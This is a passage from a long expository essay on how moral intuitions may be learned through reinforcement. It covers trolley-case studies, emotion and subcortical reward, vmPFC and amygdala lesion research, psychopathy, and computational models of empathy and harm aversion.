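Such a task can show only a limited amount about morality. The participants gained nothing by hurting the stranger, so they weren't tempted to do it. They also didn't have years of experience with the harmful action, as they might with a familiar kind of violence, because all they did was choose a picture. And the researchers designed the task so that relying on model-free values led to about as many shocks as the other method did. The experiment shows that model-free learning contributes when people find out which of their actions hurt someone, but the participants presumably already believed that hurting people is wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how they came to believe it.

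Lockwood and colleagues also compared the participants' choices with their moral judgments, and the results partly supported Cushman's theory. As it predicts, people who more firmly rejected harming one person to help several were more model-free when learning for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37). But signs of model-free learning were also associated with judging violent acts by how much suffering they would cause, whereas the theory suggests that model-free learners should judge them by how unpleasant they would be to perform.

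The researchers point out that a model-free learner responds directly to recent outcomes. In the laboratory, that meant reacting to the latest shock, whereas in the push case it is supposed to mean ignoring the outcome in favour of a value learned over many years. The same learning rule can produce both, but a measure of the first may be a poor guide to the second. The study had only 36 people, so none of these correlations is secure.

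### Greene's rats and Railton's students

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) adopts the accounts of Cushman and Crockett and asks whether we should trust intuitions learned this way. He imagines three philosophical rats that still feel an urge to press the lever when they are full. The first, a Kantian, says that pressing is its duty. The second, an Aristotelian, thinks that any rat of good character would press. The third, modelled on the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, stops because it notices that pressing does nobody any good.

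Greene argues that good intuitions require experience of cases like the ones we want to judge, and feedback that matches our values. We lack the relevant experience in the push case. We learned our horror at pushing in a world where violence against innocent people nearly always has bad results, but in the story, pushing has the best possible result. In political disputes the feedback is poor, because each group rewards its members for sharing its views. Greene concludes that intuition works well in everyday dealings with people in our own group, but that we should reason about consequences when questions are hard or divisive.

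The argument about data is persuasive if the feeling against pushing stands in for a prediction that pushing will turn out badly. But a history of how we acquired the feeling does not refute someone who thinks it is wrong to use a man to stop a trolley whatever the results, because that person never meant the feeling as a prediction. Greene replies that the utilitarian's starting point, that happiness is good, attaches value to a goal and not to a type of action. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the starting point more reliable.

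The important premise about how people actually think is that the feeling is a stored action value. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, doubts this. He thinks moral intuitions often come from rich, largely unconscious models of how people behave and what their actions lead to, much as a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule.

His first argument is that the feeling lasts too long to come from a stored value. Someone who always flicks the light switch on the way down to the cellar will keep doing so after the bulb burns out, but only for a few weeks. Philosophers have thought about the push case for years, and pushing still seems worse to them than turning the switch. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because thinking about the case never rewards anyone for pushing, and people are still punished for real pushes, so a stored value should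 survive. Cushman accepts that imagined outcomes can retrain stored values to some extent, so thinking about the case might weaken the feeling, but verdicts do shift. By the end of one of Railton's introductory ethics courses, 56% of students said that one should push.

His second argument uses new cases, which he put to his students in anonymous classroom polls. He also asked how they would feel about a friend or roommate who had acted:

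| Case | What the act involves | Said one should do it | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverting the trolley towards one person | 85% | 18% |
| Loop | Diverting it onto a loop, where one person's body stops it | 90% | – |
| Wave | Waving five workers off the track, which leads a sixth to step onto it | 87% | 13% |
| Bus | Pushing a man onto a suicide bomber to save five passengers | 70% | 20% |
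| Beckon | Beckoning a man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley | 42% | 79% |
| Push | Pushing a man off a footbridge | 41% | 78% |

Beckon and Wave involve almost the same gesture, yet twice as many students approved of waving. Bus involves a violent push, and most approved, so the verdicts don't follow the physical movement. Railton suggests that the students imagined each scene and sensed what kind of person could bring themselves to act. Although 41% said one should push the man off the footbridge, no student would have trusted a friend more for doing it. Other studies support this distrust, since people who say they would push tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy.

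These were informal polls of about 30 to 45 students, who saw one another's answers between questions. The 58% majority against beckoning could easily be due to chance, although the gap between Beckon and Wave is too large to dismiss as chance. Bus differs from the push case in many ways, including the presence of an attacker. Greene suspects that the push in Bus still triggers a negative response, which the context makes easy to override. The trust question also came after the verdicts, and people can infer what an act reveals about someone without having used that inference to decide whether the act was wrong.

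Greene concedes that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models, but he thinks they would still be inflexible. Similarly, if the rules of English grammar changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would keep sounding wrong.

One of Railton's examples suggests more flexibility than that. He asked students whether designers should program a self-driving car to swerve into a wall to spare five pedestrians, killing its passenger. In the first vote, 38% said yes, and most of the students had pictured themselves inside the car. After they saw this result, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did. A change of viewpoint seems to have corrected the first intuition, though some students may only have wanted to look consistent.

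The two men agree on more than their examples suggest. Both think that people learn most moral intuitions, that learned intuitions can be intelligent, and that a biased sample of experience produces biased intuitions. Both cite the rapid change in attitudes to same-sex marriage, which they attribute partly to people discovering that they had gay friends and relatives. In this case, new experience corrected old intuitions without requiring people to set intuition aside.

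### What a learner has to represent first

Cushman can explain the difference between Beckon and Wave. In his theory, choosing a step in a plan counts as an "action", just as a bodily movement does. Someone making coffee learns that choosing the subgoal "get milk" leads to good results. In the same way, people learn that choosing the subgoal "harm a person" leads to bad ones. Beckoning the man requires that subgoal because his body has to stop the trolley, while waving does not because the death of the sixth worker is only a side effect.

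This explanation has difficulty with Loop, where the plan also requires the man's body to stop the trolley, yet 90% approved. The theory can account for that approval only by adding that people haven't learned to associate pulling levers with bad outcomes. It can explain each result afterward, but it predicts little until someone specifies which descriptions of an act carry stored values, and how strongly.

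Reinforcement learning does not supply descriptions of actions such as "harming someone as a means". The update rule changes the value of an action in a state, and it assumes the learner can already identify both. To attach a value to "harming someone as a means", a learner must work out how a plan is supposed to succeed and which of its effects the plan depends on. May and colleagues argue that what looked like a simple aversion to pushing reflects complex judgments about how involved a person is in bringing about harm. If so, much of the moral thinking happens before the learner looks up any value. A learner could acquire such descriptions by building a model of the world, but model-free learning alone would not explain them.

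Rules that people learn from instruction pose a different problem. "Do not lie" and "do not eat pork" concern types of action, so they should fall under the model-free system. Yet parents teach them in words, and people often apply them with the kind of controlled thought that Cushman associates with the model-based system. He suggests that instruction might train the stored values directly, so that a child who hears often enough that lying is bad comes to feel that it is, or that applying a rule might itself be a mental action that the child has found rewarding. Both are possible, but together they allow the theory to accommodate almost any rule, and Cushman says that reinforcement explains only some moral norms.

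Children's understanding of rules is harder to fit into a purely model-free account. According to Railton, by the age of three or four children distinguish moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, from breaches of convention. They treat moral wrongs as more serious and will resist hurting someone even if an adult in charge makes a new rule that calls for it. Adults scold children for both kinds of offence. A child who stored only the results of past scoldings might learn that hitting is worse than talking out of turn, but would have no reason to think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

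From about the age of six, a few children refuse to eat meat although everyone else in their family eats it. No one has rewarded them for refusing, and their meals have presumably been pleasant enough. They tend to say they want to reduce animal suffering, which suggests that they care about an outcome and have worked out which of their actions contribute to it. Model-based reinforcement learning can describe such a child, but only if animal suffering already counts as bad in the child's reward function.

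## Emotion and the subcortical sources of reward

When a child gives up meat out of concern for animals, learning can transfer the badness of animal suffering to the meal, but it has to start from some reward that the child did not learn. The brain produces this *primary reward* innately, in response to food or pain, for example. Much of it originates in *subcortical systems*, the structures below the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), which also produce much of what we call emotion. Emotion may therefore supply the reward for moral learning, although sceptics tend to see emotion as something that reward learning leaves out.

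### From the brainstem to the vmPFC

The *brainstem*, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, controls innate reflexes and bodily reactions such as a racing heart. Its upper part, the midbrain, contains the dopamine neurons that respond to prediction errors. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that the brainstem also has its own visual system, which detects faces, movement and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Just above the brainstem, the *hypothalamus* regulates needs such as hunger. It also has social functions, at least in mice, where Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

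Not everything below the cortex is innate, and the amygdala and the striatum do more of the learning. The amygdala, a pair of almond-shaped clusters of cells, learns which sights, sounds and actions go with reward or harm. In Nautilus' *How your brain decides what matters*, the psychologist Elizabeth Phelps describes it as a network of specialised parts that help detect what we care about, whereas researchers used to describe it as a switch for fear. The striatum uses dopamine signals to adjust the values of actions.

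Signals from these structures reach the vmPFC, at the front of the brain. In rodents, the corresponding region cannot learn what an outcome is worth without input from the basolateral part of the amygdala (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, 2022). Joshua May, in *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, calls the vmPFC a hub where the brain weighs gut feelings against other considerations. Hu and Jiang discuss a similar proposal in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (2014) but caution that the region's precise function is still unclear.

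This anatomy suggests what happens in the brain of the child who grabs a toy. The sound of crying triggers an unpleasant reaction in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The amygdala associates grabbing with that reaction, and the striatum lowers the value of grabbing. Next time, the vmPFC weighs the expected tears against the fun of the toy. Research, mainly on animals, has firmly established the roles of these structures in learning about food and pain. We can reasonably infer that moral learning uses them in the same way, but nobody has traced the whole sequence in a child.

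### How emotion could fit into reward learning

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that emotions are manifestations of prediction errors. In its general form, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner's error signal is δ = *r* + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of its old state, V(s′) is the value of its new one, *r* is the reward for the move, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The learner feels joy when δ is positive, meaning things have just turned out better than expected, and distress when it is negative. Hope and fear are the same signals, produced when the learner imagines a future event. Broekens gives the example of his wife holding their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine. Suppose her situation has a value of 10, and she imagines a fall that would reduce it to −90. With no discounting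 and no reward, δ is −100. She feels this as fear and holds her son firmly. The boy does not look that far ahead, so he feels no fear.

In this theory, the brain computes emotion from reward. Pain contributes to *r*, but Broekens does not count it as an emotion, because its meaning is fixed. If the theory is right, a program that computes prediction errors would have at least a functional equivalent of joy and distress. But the theory covers only some of the moral emotions. Broekens excludes rage as a hard-wired reaction, although anger at wrongdoers is a large part of morality. Guilt fits better, as a kind of distress, but he notes that it also requires people to imagine themselves in someone else's place, realise that they caused the harm, and assess how bad it was. The prediction error may explain why guilt is unpleasant, but not what it is about, which depends on these other abilities.

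Guilt can also last longer than a prediction error should. The error should shrink as the learner adjusts its expectations, yet people can feel guilty for decades about something that no longer surprises them. Broekens explains rumination in depression as repeated, newly computed errors. The same might be true of guilt, but this doesn't explain why the learner's expectations never adjust enough to stop the errors.

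In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which we have received rewards, and that we have come to value for their own sake. He proposes that a concept's *affect*, the good or bad feeling attached to it, encodes at least part of its value. After an assault, a person may fear the street where it happened. Someone who fears snakes may begin to dread zoos, then any invitation that might lead to a zoo. This resembles the way value spreads backwards in a reinforcement learner.

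Sotala also explains where the reward function could have come from, using a definition by Singh and colleagues. An animal can't observe how each action affects its eventual number of descendants, so it can't learn from that directly. Evolution can still favour the reward function that leads to the most reproductive success on average:

r* = the *r* that maximises E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the life history of an animal that learns from the reward function *r*, F(h) is its reproductive success, and E is the average over the environments it might live in. A reward function that makes an infant's crying unpleasant could score well on this measure even though the parent knows nothing about genes. Sotala suggests that emotions supply some of these rewards, because they identify situations that mattered in evolution. In a simulation he cites, a learner with simple emotions learned faster than one rewarded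 only at its goal, because the emotions gave it frequent feedback.

Feelings also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it even before tasting it again and finding that they now enjoy it. An average of past rewards can't explain this, because the taste had always been unpleasant. So the brain must be able to revalue something without new experience of it. Sotala accepts that wanting and liking can occur separately, which means affect may not contain the whole value function. He calls his emphasis on liking a preliminary conjecture.

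Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the most detailed account of the innate part, in a theory that Marblestone summarises. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies primary reward along with many other training signals.

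This division creates a puzzle. Evolution could prepare the steering subsystem to react to a face or a loud noise, but not to "a scientist I admire", because each brain has to learn that concept for itself. Yet making a mistake in front of such a scientist is painful. Byrnes proposes that circuits called *Thought Assessors* connect learned concepts to innate reactions:

1. A simple event triggers an innate reaction. When a parent tickles a baby, for example, the combination of slight danger and overall safety makes the baby laugh.
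2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many learned concepts and tries to predict the reaction.
3. Connections from the concepts that improve the prediction survive, while the others weaken.
4. Later, a learned concept such as a joke can activate the assessor without any tickling, and the steering subsystem responds with laughter and the reward that goes with it.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict tears or goosebumps. In the same way, an innate reaction to the sound of crying could develop into distress at the news of a famine.

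Some evidence supports parts of this theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so a learned memory can help determine what is rewarding. None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist in people, and Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated. Its account of particular social instincts, including the drives that Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, is even more speculative.

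In a 2016 speech, Patricia Churchland presented a theory that traced such instincts in mammals to the need for food. Warm-blooded animals can forage on cold nights, but gram for gram they must eat ten times as much as cold-blooded ones. Learning well helped them find enough food, so they evolved infants with immature, adaptable brains that were helpless without care. These infants survived because evolution extended the mother's care for herself to her young, and wider attachments followed.

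Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, is central to Churchland's account. When researchers inject it into the brain of a virgin sheep, she begins to mother a lamb. They know much less about what it does in the human brain, partly because it does not readily pass into the brain from the blood. Churchland explains norms differently, as habits that the striatum, related structures and the frontal cortex learn from approval and disapproval. She describes this biology as only a platform for morality, since people still have to settle on particular rules through negotiation and good sense.

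These theories may all be partly right, because people use the word "emotion" for an infant's first cry, a lasting affection and a sudden disappointment. Byrnes and Churchland focus mainly on where reward comes from, Sotala on the values people store, and Broekens on the errors that update them. An artificial reinforcement learner has stored values and prediction errors but lacks the innate source of reward that makes mammals care about each other.

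### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

If emotion only motivated people to act on their moral judgments, people with blunted emotions should judge as others do. Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007) with six patients who had suffered damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain as adults. The patients' intellect was generally intact, but they showed much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than normal, and they did not sweat at disturbing pictures as most people do. The vmPFC sends signals to the brainstem regions that produce such responses. The patients, 12 healthy people and 12 people with brain damage elsewhere answered questions about 50 scenarios.

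The patients judged normally when the harm was indirect, as in the switch case. In 13 harder dilemmas about direct harm, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people, the odds that a patient would endorse the act were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If 20% of healthy people endorsed an act, about 54% of patients would. In eight other cases of direct harm, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the act.

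So people with badly blunted social emotions could still recognise plain wrongs. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew, and relied on, explicit rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When the rules conflicted, they lacked the feeling that would normally count against the harm. With only six patients, the difference from the healthy group was of borderline statistical significance, but other researchers have found the same pattern. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm, while vmPFC patients show no such response before endorsing it.

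Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) does more than reduce emotion. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, even though it costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled frustration. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that the patients also tend to neglect intentions and to judge attempted or accidental harm mainly by its outcome. Their unusual verdicts may therefore come partly from a failure to combine different kinds of information.

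*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* reports that people with one form of frontotemporal dementia also favour utilitarian choices and have blunted emotions. Unlike the six vmPFC patients, they have particular trouble with low-conflict cases.

All six of those patients had decades of moral learning before they were injured. Injuries in childhood do more harm. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) describes patients who suffered vmPFC damage at age 16 or younger. They were more likely than other groups to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. One patient thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Approval was highest among those injured before age five, while those injured as adults, like healthy people, rarely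 approved.

One girl was hit by a vehicle at 15 months and seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She went on to steal, lie and assault people, and never expressed remorse.

The Iowa researchers suggest that the vmPFC lets children learn from experience that selfish acts are unpleasant. A child with early damage might get the same scoldings for grabbing toys but learn much less from them. These patients still approved of lying to save other people from physical harm, so they seemed to appreciate that others' welfare matters, but they had trouble weighing it against their own interests. But such patients are rare, and an early brain injury can disrupt friendships and schooling, which might account for some of the difference.

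A larger study measured the learning directly. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, compared 28 adults who had vmPFC damage with 21 people who had damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Participants chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some rounds the points became money for the participant, in some they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they benefited nobody. The model that best fitted their choices used one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones:

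Q ← Q + α₊δ if δ is positive

Q ← Q + α₋δ if δ is negative

Relative to rounds in which nobody benefited, the patients were less accurate than both other groups when learning for the stranger, and they had a lower α₊. A lower rate slows learning from wins. For example, if a symbol starts with a value of 0 and a win is worth 1, three wins in a row raise the value to 0.78 when α₊ is 0.4, but only to 0.49 when α₊ is 0.2.

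The patients also lost the usual advantage in learning for themselves, so the damage did not just make them selfish. Their answers to an empathy questionnaire did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. This is good evidence that the vmPFC contributes to reinforcement learning on other people's behalf, and that this learning can suffer even when people report normal empathy. It doesn't show how people come to care about strangers.

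### Damage to the amygdala

Damage to the amygdala can have the opposite effect on moral judgment. Van Honk and colleagues gave the same 50 scenarios to five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder that had damaged the basolateral amygdala on both sides but spared the rest. In dilemmas about sacrificing a life, the patients agreed to the sacrifice 61 percentage points less often than 11 healthy people of similar age, IQ and background. All 11 healthy people said they would turn the switch to save five people, but none of the patients did. The patients also all refused to sacrifice one person for a vaccine that would save millions.

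The patients understood the consequences, but four of the five said the sacrifice was too distressing or painful to make. Van Honk and colleagues explain this with research on rodents, in which the basolateral amygdala supports choosing actions by their outcomes and a neighbouring part, the central-medial amygdala, supports habits. They argue that without the basolateral amygdala, the vmPFC has no access to the value of saving five people, so the learned aversion to killing determines the patients' choice. If they are right, emotional systems contribute to choosing to save the greater number as well as to the resistance to killing, as Cushman's theory implies.

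However, the patients' own explanation also fits a simpler theory, that the damage strengthened the aversion and left the value of saving lives intact. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, also approved of fewer sacrifices, and their skin responses showed increased emotional arousal. The effect is therefore not specific to damage to the basolateral amygdala.

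Van Honk and colleagues also speculate that their patients don't routinely distinguish themselves from others. In an earlier experiment, these patients had entrusted strangers with twice as much money as healthy people did, without expecting a fair return. But Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that the generosity of people with such damage falls more steeply as recipients become more socially distant. Differences in empathy did not explain this steeper decline, which is hard to reconcile with van Honk and colleagues' speculation.

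### Psychopathy and the victim's distress

In *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, Blair, Marsh and colleagues explain psychopathy as a failure of emotional learning. People with psychopathy have little empathy or guilt and often commit crimes, but they show no general problem with reasoning. In 1995 Blair proposed that most people have a *violence inhibition mechanism*, an innate aversive response to sad or frightened faces. A child who makes someone cry learns to associate this response with the act, and eventually finds even the thought of the act unpleasant. In the later version of the theory, the amygdala forms the association, and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, uses it to make decisions. According to the theory, people with psychopathy do not form this association properly.

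This is close to a reinforcement learning theory in which other people's distress is a source of primary reward. It can also explain why a child thinks that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair and colleagues distinguish between two signals. A breach of convention makes other people angry, whereas a moral wrong makes a victim suffer. Suppose that a victim's distress counts as −5 and a teacher's anger as −6:

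| Act | While the rule is in force | After the teacher lifts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting | −11 | −5 |
| Talking in class | −6 | 0 |

Hitting remains bad after the anger disappears. But the child has to predict distress and anger separately, because a single stored value of −11 does not show how much of it depends on the anger. Byrnes's many Thought Assessors could supply these separate predictions.

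An experiment by the psychologist Judith Smetana supports the view that the victim's reaction plays a role in moral judgment. She described acts with a nonsense word, "dool", so that participants could judge them only by what followed. Participants treated dool as a moral wrong when another person cried, and as a breach of convention when the teacher told off the person who did it.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that natural disasters also cause suffering, yet we call them bad rather than wrong. An association with distress can't explain this distinction by itself. Blair and colleagues accept that theory of mind is critical to much moral reasoning, but they think the basic aversion can develop without it. They point out that autistic children, who often have difficulty with theory of mind, still distinguish moral from conventional wrongs.

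Researchers disagree about whether people with psychopathy can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. In Blair's 1995 study, inmates with psychopathy treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, perhaps to impress the researchers. To remove any such incentive, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in a 2012 study, told inmates how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to identify those. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the inmates did. May concludes that only some inmates with psychopathy have difficulty with the distinction.

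Age may matter too. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals* reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits make a wider range of abnormal moral judgments than adults with the same traits. The adults may have matured in their moral judgment, or they may have learned which answers sound acceptable.

If adults with psychopathy can identify moral wrongs but don't care about them, their lack of emotion affects motivation more than judgment. That would fit the evidence Yu and colleagues cite that people with psychopathy give normal verdicts on moral dilemmas. But psychopathy also involves poor attention, delusions of grandeur and difficulty learning from punishment, as May notes, so it is not a pure case of missing emotion.

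### Does a moral learner need feelings?

Sentimentalists, in the tradition of David Hume and Adam Smith, believe that moral judgment depends on emotions such as compassion and indignation in a way that other judgments do not. May compares moral judgments, on this view, to judgments of beauty. People can accept that Tehran is the capital of Iran without feeling anything, but it is hard to see how anyone could truly believe that a valley is breathtaking without ever having felt awe. Rationalists believe that moral judgment is fundamentally inference, often unconscious, about consequences, intentions and rules. They accept that feelings help people reason about morality, as they do about anything else.

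The adult vmPFC patients could still recognise plain wrongs, which gives rationalists some support. May adds that people with such damage struggle with all kinds of decisions, even which apples to buy, so their deficit is not specific to morality. Sentimentalists can reply that these patients learned their moral rules while their emotions were intact. They can also point to the patients injured in childhood, who judged selfish acts abnormally. A rationalist may answer that these children lost a general ability to learn from experience. The evidence that emotion matters to moral development is still stronger than the evidence that every moral judgment requires a feeling at the time.

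The two sides also disagree about a machine that has a reward signal but no feelings. A sentimentalist would consider its moral judgments second-hand, even if they were all correct. The philosopher Jesse Prinz compares such cases to people blind from birth, who can say that ripe bananas are yellow only because others have seen them. May, a rationalist, expects an android could acquire moral judgment if it lived among other social creatures and had general abilities to learn, predict outcomes and understand minds. He thinks it would probably need goals or desires as well, and a reward function could provide those.

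Rationalism is therefore more encouraging for attempts to build a moral learner, but sentimentalism doesn't rule one out. A sentimentalist who accepted Broekens's theory might say that a machine has the relevant emotions if it computes prediction errors from other people's suffering. Studies of brain damage can't settle this, because the damage disrupts feelings and learning signals together. None of these studies describes the informative case, a patient who no longer feels anything at another person's distress but whose brain still learns from it normally.

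## Empathy as a signal for learning

Distress at another person's pain can change behaviour much as a scolding does. A child who grabs a toy and sees the other child cry has a *vicarious* response, an unpleasant feeling about something that happened to someone else. If the feeling is worse than the child expected, the prediction error lowers the value the child places on grabbing. Pleasure can work the same way, since a child who shares a toy may enjoy the other's delight and share more often.

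To include other people, we can add a term to the prediction error:

δ = r(self) + w × r(other) − V

Here r(self) is what the learner receives, r(other) is what the other person receives, and V is the total the learner expected. The weight *w* measures how strongly the learner responds to the other person's outcome. If *w* is 0, the learner learns nothing from watching someone suffer.

Van Gurp, Hoog and colleagues (2020), in *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats*, tested whether *w* is above 0 in rats. The rats first learned that a cue fully predicted a reward for themselves. An animal that already expects its reward has no prediction error, so it normally learns nothing about a second cue presented with the first. But the rats did learn about the second cue when it also predicted a reward for a partner. If a rat expects a reward of 1, gets 1, and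 responds to its partner's reward with a further 0.2, the error is 0.2 instead of 0. This is good evidence that another's reward can drive learning, though it doesn't show why the rats found their partner's reward rewarding.

In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), Lockwood, Apps and colleagues looked for such a signal in people learning to win points for themselves, for a stranger or for nobody. Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area within the vmPFC, tracked prediction errors when people were learning for the stranger. More empathic people learned faster for the stranger, and their activity in this area was more specific to learning for someone else. Gueguen and colleagues later gave the same task to patients with vmPFC damage and found that damage to this area disrupts learning for others, which indicates that the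 area contributes to such learning.

People can learn faster without having a higher learning rate. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, adolescents who were better at understanding others' feelings made better choices for other people but had lower learning rates. A low rate helps when outcomes are unreliable. Suppose a symbol wins 75% of the time and has a learned value of 0.75. After one loss, a learning rate (α) of 0.5 lowers the value to 0.375, while a rate of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.675. A learner with the lower rate is therefore more likely to stay with the better symbol.

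A behaviour learned through empathy may later persist without it. Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, discuss an experiment in which Basile and colleagues removed this brain region from monkeys. The monkeys could no longer learn which actions helped another monkey, but they still performed the helpful actions they had already learned. Stored values would explain this, and might also explain why people who suffer vmPFC damage as adults still recognise obvious wrongs.

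### The price of a stranger's pain

In these tasks, helping the other person cost the participants almost nothing. To measure what people will give up, researchers offer them extra money in return for extra electric shocks, either to themselves or to someone else. They usually describe the choice with a harm-aversion model, which *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* gives as

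ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

ΔV is how much better or worse the harmful option is for the person choosing, Δm is the extra money it brings, and Δs is the number of extra shocks. The weight κ runs from 0, for someone who would accept any number of shocks for a profit, to 1, for someone who would refuse any sum. Take an offer of £8 for five extra shocks to a stranger:

| κ | Money | Shocks | ΔV | Choice |
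|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | 5.4 | Accept |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | −2.4 | Refuse |

The first person would accept anything over 25p a shock, and the second would want more than £4. People are not perfectly consistent, so *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) converts the difference in value, ΔV, into a probability. In the example, the chance of accepting is 1/(1 + e^(−γΔV)), where γ measures consistency. If γ is 1, the second person would still take the money about 8% of the time.

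The model fits well. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), a version that weighted shocks to oneself and to others separately, and allowed for people's special dislike of losses, correctly predicted about 84% of choices. Most people give the stranger's shocks more weight. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014) found that they give up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017) replicated this, but also found that people do not put a stranger's gains above their own pain.

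Vicarious pain can't easily explain the higher weight, because watching a shock presumably hurts less than receiving one. People may also dislike being responsible for the harm, or feel they have no right to trade someone else's comfort for money. The weight κ combines all such motives into one number, so it can measure how much a person will pay to prevent harm, but not how much of that comes from empathy.

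### Learning when money and shocks conflict

In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) studied people who had to learn the effects of their choices while tempted to do harm. Seventy-nine people took part online and 27 in a laboratory, 25 of them in a brain scanner.

In each block, participants chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar symbols. The "lucrative" symbol brought high pay 80% of the time and, also 80% of the time, a painful shock to another person's hand. The "considerate" symbol brought low pay and a mild shock at the same rate. The computer drew the pay and the shock separately, so a choice occasionally brought high pay without a painful shock. Participants saw their pay as a number but had to judge the shock from a video of the victim's face. (The videos were recordings, and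 no other participant received any shocks, though the researchers let people believe otherwise until the end.)

Online, 29 people came to favour the considerate symbol, 24 favoured the lucrative one and 26 showed no clear preference. In the laboratory, the numbers were 13, 3 and 11. Fornari and colleagues suspect that people acted more considerately in the laboratory because an experimenter was nearby and the shocks seemed to be happening live.

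To find out what people had stored, the researchers removed one of the outcomes in some of the online blocks. After ten choices, they announced that the next ten would bring either no money or no shocks. The eleventh choice mattered most because participants made it before seeing any new outcome and had to rely on what they had already learned.

Consider someone who cares mostly about the shocks, giving them a weight of 0.9 and money a weight of 0.1. Count high pay or a mild shock as +1, and low pay or a painful shock as −1. An outcome that is good 80% of the time then averages 0.6. After full learning, the three models that Fornari and colleagues compared give these values once the shocks stop:

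| What the person stored | Lucrative symbol | Considerate symbol | Eleventh choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined value | −0.48 | 0.48 | Considerate, as before |
| Separate values, without the weights | 0.6 | −0.6 | Usually lucrative |
| Separate values, with the weights | 0.06 | −0.06 | Close to even |

The results matched the last row best. When the shocks stopped, considerate participants chose the considerate symbol about half the time, down from about 80%. When the money stopped instead, they carried on as before. Participants who had favoured the lucrative symbol showed the opposite pattern. So people tracked money and shocks separately, but their preferences influenced what they expected.

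Participants' own estimates of how often each symbol led to high pay or a painful shock are consistent with this. All groups had learned something about both outcomes, so even the people who favoured the lucrative symbol knew, at least roughly, which symbol hurt someone. But they distinguished the symbols more sharply by pay, while considerate people distinguished them more sharply by shocks.

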